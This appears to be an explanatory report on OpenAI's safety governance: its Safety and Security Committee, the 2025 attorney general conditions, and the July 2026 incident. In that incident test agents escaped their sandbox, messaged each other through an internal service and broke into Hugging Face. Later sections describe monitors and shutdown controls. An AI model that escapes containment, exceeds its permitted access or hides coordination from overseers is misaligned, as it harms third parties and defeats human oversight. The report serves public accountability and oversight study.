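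The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on what the company tells it. The 2024 arrangements included regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams and reports on models after release, so executives are not its only source. But those teams work for management, which can reorganize them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The team measures dangerous capabilities, and its measurements are the starting point for everything the committee later reads. Because the committee's briefings are tied to releases, it is also unclear how the committee learns of trouble during testing, such as when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

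The committee gained expertise on September 9, 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He is only an observer on the OpenAI PBC's board. He also remains an adviser at the US government's AI testing center, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but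 the committee's own record does not yet make that possible.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If the assessors can report their findings directly to the SSC, its members will be able to compare management's briefings with an account that management did not write.

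## The attorney general conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would keep the power to halt a release. In return, the two states let OpenAI turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a step toward a stock market listing. These conditions are the only published rules about the SSC that OpenAI cannot change on its own.

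### Why two states had a say

Both attorneys general relied on their authority over charities, not on a law about AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors sold its assets for too little or neglected its purpose, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing those duties. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits from elsewhere.

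Under OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, both states would have lost most of their authority over the company. The PBC would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. Because the attorneys general supervise charities rather than PBCs, they would have had little say over OpenAI's models.

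Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. California signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Both states agreed not to oppose the recapitalization in exchange for about 20 commitments, which are nearly the same in the two documents. Bonta said California had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

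California's memorandum is between the state and OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI filed the founding documents of the public benefit corporation (PBC) only on October 28, and the PBC is not named as a party. If the PBC ignored a condition, the state's most direct complaint under the memorandum would be that the nonprofit had failed to make its subsidiary comply. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit.

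### The nonprofit's Class N stock

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N shares. While it holds them, it alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove directors (clause 2). Under clause 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its mission, selling material assets and creating new shares that vote on directors. None of the six concerns the training or release of a model.

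The PBC's stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit started with 26% of the stock. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. This protection weakens each time the PBC issues shares to others.

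Not For Private Gain calls the new arrangement a significant downgrade. From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit had management-level control of the for-profit business, so it could intervene in any decision. The nonprofit now chooses the PBC's directors and has a say over the six listed actions and over safety and security, but the PBC runs everything else.

### Decisions on the mission alone

On safety and security issues, Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, instead of balancing several interests as a PBC's directors usually do. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers SSC members when they act for the committee. The rule is in the article of the PBC's certificate of incorporation that sets out the company's public benefit, and the PBC cannot amend that article without the nonprofit's written approval.

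The rule is a large gain for safety compared with an ordinary PBC, because a director who votes to delay a profitable release does not have to show that she gave investors' losses due weight. It is weaker than OpenAI's old structure, which put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the rule does not expressly cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

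Clause 8 excludes a motive but doesn't require any particular decision. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and may approve a risky release for that reason alone. The nonprofit's finances make the excluded motive harder to distinguish from permitted ones. The nonprofit holds a warrant that entitles it to more PBC stock if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC toward speed. Since the nonprofit is supposed to spend its money on the mission, a director could argue that even this gain serves the mission.

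OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". Clause 8 includes whatever SSC members do in that role, but it does not settle which matters the committee may take up. The release of a powerful new model plainly qualifies, while a decision to shorten testing or resume a paused training run might not. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which may or may not qualify.

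### The committee's approval right

Before the recapitalization, the SSC belonged to the board in charge of the whole organization. The staff who build and release models now work for the PBC, which has its own board, and a committee of one company cannot normally give orders to another. Clause 9 therefore keeps the SSC in the nonprofit and requires the nonprofit and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization," over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

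An approval right is stronger than the power to delay that OpenAI announced in 2024, but the word "effective" leaves some doubt about whether the SSC has one. The word could describe a formal veto, or an arrangement that usually has the same result because managers wait for the committee to finish its review. The contract would settle this if it specified which decisions management must bring to the SSC and whether management can proceed if the committee doesn't respond.

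OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 15, 2024 board resolution from which clause 9 takes the committee's authority. California is entitled to a prompt copy of the contract and any material amendment, so its attorney general should know how strong the right is, but the public and OpenAI's employees do not know.

Clause 11 recognizes that the SSC "has and will continue to have" authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore act without finding a breach of the Preparedness Framework. If it distrusted the tests, it could stop a model that scored below every threshold. It could also stop a model that management had cleared under a weaker version of the framework. Of all the conditions, this one gives the most protection against a company rewriting its rules to avoid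 breaking them.

The clause expressly covers halting a release but not withdrawing a model already in use, although the broader phrase "require mitigation measures" could cover a withdrawal. Clause 9 gives the SSC oversight of model development as well as deployment, but whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test probably depends on the unpublished documents.

Clause 10 covers the information the SSC needs to use these powers. The committee's chair must be a member of the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and must receive everything regularly shared with that board, plus any other information the board receives about AI safety. This stops the PBC's directors from withholding safety reports from the chair, but it gives the chair no right to reports that managers never send to the board. If management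 overruled its safety advisers and told no director, the chair would not learn of it through clause 10.

Under the old structure, the current chair, Zico Kolter, had a vote on the board that controlled the business. He can now attend the PBC board's meetings but cannot vote. Clause 10 names him as chair at the time of the recapitalization but does not protect him from being replaced afterwards.

### What OpenAI must tell the states

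Clause 18 requires members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior PBC staff to be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". SSC members are not required to attend these meetings, so the state may hear about safety mainly from the managers the SSC oversees.

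Under clause 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware's version does not cover headquarters moves. The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The state does not get a veto, but the notice period gives it time to prepare a lawsuit.

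The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the state about a breach of its safety framework. It mentions "applicable risk thresholds" but does not name the Preparedness Framework or require OpenAI to have such a framework. OpenAI does not have to give notice before deleting a safeguard requirement or releasing a model that its own staff consider unsafe, although it must do so before moving its headquarters to Nevada. A breach might be discussed at a quarterly meeting if someone puts it on the agenda. The closest provision to a safety notice is clause 11, which requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority.

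The main clauses differ in how much they add to what existed before:

| Clause | What it secures | What kind of change it is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Safety decisions on the mission alone | Old duty, narrower in scope but harder to remove |
| 9 | SSC in the nonprofit, with a contractual approval right | Old power, harder to remove |
| 10 | Chair outside the PBC board, with observation rights | Disclosure to the chair, and a new rule on who can be chair |
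| 11 | Power to halt releases that the thresholds permit | Old power, harder to remove |
| 14 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | New rule on membership, without new powers |
| 17 | Public report on the mission at least once a year | Disclosure |
| 18 | Regular meetings with the attorney general | Disclosure |
| 19 | 21 days' notice of four listed changes | Disclosure, with time to go to court |
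| 24 | Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court | New power for the state |

The wording of clauses 9 and 11 supports Kolter's remark in November 2025 that the SSC had largely kept its existing authority. It gained no clear new power over models. But the conditions matter more than his remark suggests, because they make the SSC harder to weaken or abolish. In 2024, the board could have done either by resolution, without telling anyone outside. Now it would have to warn an attorney general who could take the nonprofit to court. The nonprofit also cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent (clause 27).

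The remark also omits that the nonprofit's board lost its general control of the business, although the SSC under it kept its authority. If a dangerous decision falls outside "safety and security", the nonprofit can no longer overrule it and may have to replace the directors responsible instead.

### Nine directors with two jobs

The nonprofit has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's board. When they act for the nonprofit, they owe their loyalty to its mission and the public. When they act for the PBC, they must also consider investors, except on safety and security matters. In a vote to remove the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the nonprofit's directors would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues. The nonprofit's approval rights under clause 7 have the same weakness, because a director who supported a proposal on the PBC's board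 is unlikely to block it on the nonprofit's.

Clause 21 calls for annual training on the directors' duties to each board. The PBC's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, so an officer of the PBC helps teach the nonprofit's directors how to supervise the PBC. Clause 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

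On a strict reading, the requirement is easily met, because Altman is the only director who works for the company. Critics also look at outside business ties. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are OpenAI customers prominent enough to feature on its website. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the deal, lists D'Angelo, an original member of the SSC, among three OpenAI insiders with personal equity in Cerebras. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

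The SSC is less exposed to the overlap than the full board. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Paul Christiano joined both the committee and the nonprofit's board. If the members from 2024 are all still there, two of the SSC's five members, Christiano and Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board, and they would need one more vote for a majority. Without Christiano, the committee would have four members, and Kolter would need two of the other three.

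### The first year of compliance

Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, gave the nonprofit its second separate director several weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this satisfied clause 14 but calls it the "bare minimum".

The two states worded this condition differently. Delaware wanted at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board, and OpenAI now has them. California asked that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", in addition to the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors at that time should have left the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment does not meet the condition. If it refers to the date of the deadline, his appointment is enough. There is no public sign that California objects. Adding Christiano did not reduce the number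 of directors who sit on both boards, as the stricter reading would have required.

Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, more than a month after the recapitalization's first anniversary. The clause sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it may publish the first year's report some time after the year ends. But without the report, the public lacks its best chance to learn whether the SSC has used its approval right and what staff it has.

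There is little other evidence. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments in September 2026, it found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the PBC's board. It did not find an outright breach of any commitment.

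The SSC's resources are an odd weak point, because clause 13 is among the strongest in the memorandum. It requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. If the SSC lacks full-time help, as its critics fear, the nonprofit can use this clause to get it. The directors may not have asked, or may have been content with the help they received.

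### Enforcement in court

California can sue over a breach of the conditions, and clause 24 requires such suits to be heard in San Francisco Superior Court. The attorneys general can also use their ordinary powers over charities to challenge in court directors who breach their duties to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain argues that this would allow them to intervene if the SSC let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. To win, a state would need evidence of the directors' reasons. The group wants the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of each important decision, but the conditions don't require them.

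In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the *Musk v. Altman* trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The memorandum gives California some room to do so. The state agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out no material facts (clause 22), and it reserved its other rights (clause 28). A material fact that OpenAI left out in 2025 would probably be a stronger ground for reopening the deal than disappointment with how the company has behaved since.

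California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but under other laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses both the nonprofit and the PBC of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law through unsafe testing, including the tests that led to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies but does not mention the memorandum.

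The state had practical reasons to prefer these laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can seek $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and it is also asking for profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The memorandum sets no penalties, and its safety clauses deal more with who decides, and on what grounds, than with how careful OpenAI must be. To win under clause 8, the state would have to prove that directors weighed something other than the mission, which is much harder than showing that agents escaped from a test.

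The lawsuit also casts doubt on the information clauses. Bonta's office had been entitled to quarterly meetings and timely information for almost a year when it served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Still, the state probably would not have needed a subpoena if OpenAI had answered its questions at the regular meetings.

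### What happened to Ben & Jerry's independent board

OpenAI is not the first business to promise by contract that a separate group of directors will protect its mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Both AI companies raise billions from investors who want profits, but let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. Fried and Reiter think this tension may be unmanageable.

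When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted two decades without a public dispute. In 2021, the board announced it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected, and boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. In 2022, Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

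The contractual rights of Ben & Jerry's independent board had not prevented the outcome the board most wanted to avoid. Unilever later dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive and said that it had "informed the Independent Board", which had once been able to overrule Unilever. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business, so further disputes with the board would no longer affect it.

OpenAI's case differs from Ben & Jerry's most in its ownership structure. Ben & Jerry's independent directors sat on the board of a subsidiary whose parent wanted profits. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that this arrangement leaves a mission-driven subsidiary fatally exposed to a parent with different motives. At OpenAI, the nonprofit sits above the business and appoints its directors. Unilever could sell its ice cream division without the independent directors' consent, but the PBC's investors cannot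 sell the company without the nonprofit's, because clause 7 requires its approval for a sale of material assets. Two state governments also have an interest in the nonprofit's rights, and if the nonprofit failed to defend those rights, an attorney general could still go to court.

In 2022, Unilever gave another company permanent rights to do what the board was trying to prevent. That method is harder to rule out, because such a license might not count as a sale of material assets under clause 7. OpenAI's partner Microsoft already has broad rights to its technology, and according to Not For Private Gain, those rights no longer exclude AGI. It isn't publicly known whether an SSC halt on an OpenAI release would also bind Microsoft.

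Fried takes the comparison as a warning that mission guardians are too hard to remove and can hurt investors while achieving the opposite of what they intended, as Fried thinks OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, though "they're probably not going to do anything crazy". OpenAI's safety critics instead fear that these directors will do too little.

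Both concerns can be right, because they apply to different boards. Ben & Jerry's directors were independent enough to start a dispute, but they could not win it. OpenAI's directors have stronger legal powers and the backing of an attorney general, but most of them also help run the company they would be opposing. Even a determined board would face the same problem as in 2023, because no condition prevents employees from leaving or a large investor from hiring them.

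### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI may go public in 2027 or sooner. The conditions do not mention a listing, and going public would not by itself end the nonprofit's rights, which last as long as it holds its Class N stock. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that these rights and the SSC's contract would remain in force after a listing.

A stock market listing would still put pressure on the directors. New shares would dilute the nonprofit's stake, making it easier for other stockholders to assemble the two-thirds of votes needed to remove a director. Suing over a failure to balance the required interests would also become much easier, because the minimum stake needed to sue would fall from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. Directors who had delayed a release could answer that clause 8 forbade them to consider investors' returns, and a court might then have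 to decide what "safety and security" means.

Investors might instead demand different terms before they buy. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. California could refuse, since OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone.

But the nonprofit might lose control of the PBC without ending the memorandum. Clause 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, and nine of the board's eleven directors also serve the PBC. Giving it up would probably count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice. If Bonta's office objected, it would have to persuade a court that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

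## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what reached OpenAI's committee

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this, but some of its staff had seen warning signs since late May. By the time of the intrusion, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had held its approval right under the attorney general conditions for almost nine months, so it arguably had the power to stop the tests. There is no public evidence that anyone told its members about the warnings before the intrusion.

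Most of what outsiders know about the human decisions comes from two accounts OpenAI published on August 26, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both focus on the models' behavior and identify staff only by role. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

### Six weeks of warnings

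Around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. OpenAI had meant to prevent both. The company has not said which team it was or whom the team told. The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but the team may not have considered what it saw a violation.

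On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report. This was the clearest missed chance, because the staff had most of the relevant facts. They may have thought hacking was normal in a hacking test. The word "advised" suggests somebody else had the final say, but OpenAI has not said who, or whether the advice went beyond the security staff.

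Late on July 4, the agents overloaded the shared service and it stopped working. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software, on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet.

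OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. But one team had seen the messages in May, and on-call staff had identified the message board on June 27. Either nobody passed these findings on, or the leaders overlooked them. The leaders repaired the service much as they might have after an ordinary break-in, without asking whether it was safe to keep testing these models.

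By July 7, OpenAI had told an outside supplier about the flaw in its software, but there is no sign that it had told the SSC anything. Restarting the tests looks like a safety and security decision, so the committee might have had the right to approve it. But the contract that defines this right is secret, and part-time directors would not normally approve the restart of a routine test. The committee could more realistically have stepped in if someone had told it that agents kept getting around their restrictions.

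### Two weeks from restart to disclosure

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

For about a week after the intrusion ended, nobody who could have stopped the models knew what they had done. On July 19, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside the company's own systems, and they began shutting down the test. On July 20, they compared evidence with Hugging Face and found that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

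OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". But according to the complaint from the California Attorney General's Office, which sued OpenAI in November, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's chronology supports part of each account. Its staff found the agents in OpenAI's own network without outside help, but they recognized the connection to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public and shared what it knew.

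Stopping the models took several more days, even with much of the company working on the response. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and by July 23 had shut down all known work involving the same family of research models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. If the SSC had ordered a halt in early July, management might have needed just as long to carry it out.

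### What the committee heard

Once OpenAI understood the scale of the problem, its teams reported regularly to "executive leadership". OpenAI's chronology does not mention anyone above that level.

OpenAI first mentioned the SSC in its July 21 disclosure, which said the company was "regularly briefing" the committee on emergency restrictions in its research systems. OpenAI had connected its models to the intrusion only a day earlier, so "regularly" can hardly have meant more than one or two briefings and a plan for more. On July 24, a spokesperson said the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI promised to go over the finished review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework".

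In the August report, OpenAI wrote that its investigation and repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes", and described the standing duties of the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. It did not say what either body concluded or asked for.

This is reasonable evidence that the committee heard soon after management understood what had happened, but it doesn't show what the members knew before then. If nobody told them about the July 5 incident, they had no chance to act. But they may have heard about it and seen no reason to object to the restart. In that case, the committee misjudged a warning and has since been overseeing an inquiry that ought to cover its own mistake.

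Not For Private Gain, whose authors had opposed the restructuring, raised the same question in September 2026. It said it did not know whether the SSC had played any role in the events before the intrusion, or whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. It called on OpenAI to disclose both in its first annual report on the mission, which is now overdue. One of the authors, Tyler Whitmer, has since become a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a suit against OpenAI and four other AI developers, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The group is therefore not a neutral critic, but its account of the intrusion relies largely on facts that OpenAI published.

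Not For Private Gain considers the intrusion foreseeable and avoidable, citing the advice of June 27, the restart on July 7 and one employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI conceded some of this in its August post, which said that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, was more guarded and said that the signs "could have" done so.

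OpenAI and Not For Private Gain differ more on what went wrong. OpenAI says its staff did not yet understand what they were seeing, and that agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. Not For Private Gain cites the intrusion as a reason to doubt that OpenAI is obeying the condition that safety decisions must rest on the mission alone. OpenAI's explanation fits the known facts better, though it amounts to an admission that escalation failed. The mission-only rule binds directors and SSC members, and there is no evidence that any of them knew about the restart. If security staff and researchers decided on the restart among themselves, the rule did not apply to that decision.

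Outsiders have had little success in finding out more. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, and they published their own report on the intrusion, but it covered the agents' behavior, not who at OpenAI had known about it. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California tried subpoenas before it sued.

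### Whether OpenAI broke its framework

Two models took part in the intrusion. The framework clearly covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial product. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the framework covered it only if it was an agent that substantially advanced what AI systems can do. There is a good argument that it was, because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and in July described it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

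OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity capability as High. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, this rating requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before an external release, and "probably" safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. The test was not an external release, so it did not require the safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI could argue that it was not large-scale internal use either. OpenAI had some security controls, and their failure does not prove that it broke a promise to have them.

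The case for a breach is stronger if either model had reached the Critical level, because OpenAI's framework then requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the intrusion as a sign that OpenAI's models had done so. OpenAI's technical report partly supports them, concluding that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". If the research model was already at the Critical level in early July, OpenAI tested it without the safeguards that its framework required.

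OpenAI could reply that the framework sets its thresholds for a single model, whereas about 700 agents took part in the attack and pooled their work. It could also say that nobody had yet determined that the model was Critical. The second reply shows a weakness in the framework, because OpenAI uses test results to decide which safeguards a model needs but switches some safeguards off during the tests to see the model's full ability. A model can therefore be at its most dangerous before the framework requires any special precautions from the people testing it.

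On the public evidence, most of what went wrong fell outside the framework, although the argument about the Critical level is serious. Not For Private Gain also points to a possible procedural lapse. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but the text has not changed since April 2025. The company may have reviewed it and decided not to change it, which would satisfy the promise.

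California's lawsuit does not depend on whether OpenAI broke its own rules, because a company can be careless without breaking them. The state accuses OpenAI of putting "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

### Astra and the rule on halting development

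OpenAI reacted much faster to a warning about its next model, Astra. On the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability. The next day it published the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

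Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But on July 19, agents running on another model from the same family had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, as the company disclosed in its August report. OpenAI therefore had a reason to worry about Astra more than two weeks before the tests confirmed the danger.

OpenAI continued some work on Astra, although it had still not specified the safeguards that its framework required before development of a Critical model could continue. The company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

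Whether this broke the rule depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. OpenAI's August 7 post listed the measures it was introducing, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. If such a list is enough, OpenAI was free to continue any work that followed those measures. On that reading, the company can publish a list that no outsider has checked and end a halt on the day it begins. OpenAI could also argue that the duty to halt began only on September 1, when it confirmed the Critical rating, and that it had been more cautious than the framework required.

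The August 7 post does not mention the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether either took part in the decision. OpenAI paused work on Astra within about a day of its finding, whereas the agents' behavior had worried at least one team for weeks before the July intrusion. Part of the difference is surely that the intrusion had made everyone more careful. But the Astra warning was also easier to act on, because it came from a planned test and staff knew from the framework what a bad result would mean. The June alert went to security responders, who had no published rule on when an agent's behavior was serious enough to stop a test.

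### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI tried to supply such a rule in its August plan. It promised to specify which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can pause a run, who decides whether to notify affected companies and who can approve a restart. These promises suggest that nobody was sure of the answers in June and July.

OpenAI's monitoring system now pages safety, security and research staff about the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. They had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would probably have required them to pause the test if the system had ranked the alert among the most severe.

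The monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, were not running on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the intrusion to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior. Better detection would not have been enough, because the June alert did reach people who could have raised the alarm.

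OpenAI says that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and that the security work has delayed its research. Managers therefore have a continuing reason to relax the rules once the July intrusion is less fresh in their minds, and an overseer outside management could help resist that pressure.

So far, OpenAI seems to be using its new powers. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed this on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In May, by contrast, work had continued after a team saw agents reach the internet. The company also said it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when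 it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI can also now stop a run more quickly. On November 9 it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI work, according to the announcements on its *Safety* page. EconoTimes reported that the system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and that the most capable research models also stop if Control Room fails. In July, OpenAI needed more than a week to find and shut down every version of the models involved.

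It is less clear whether reports of incidents will now reach higher levels of the company. OpenAI's August plan did not set a severity level at which someone must inform the SSC. The November publication requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. Employees can flag incidents for possible disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members management appoints. If the group and management both wanted to keep an incident quiet, nothing in these published rules would bring it to the SSC.

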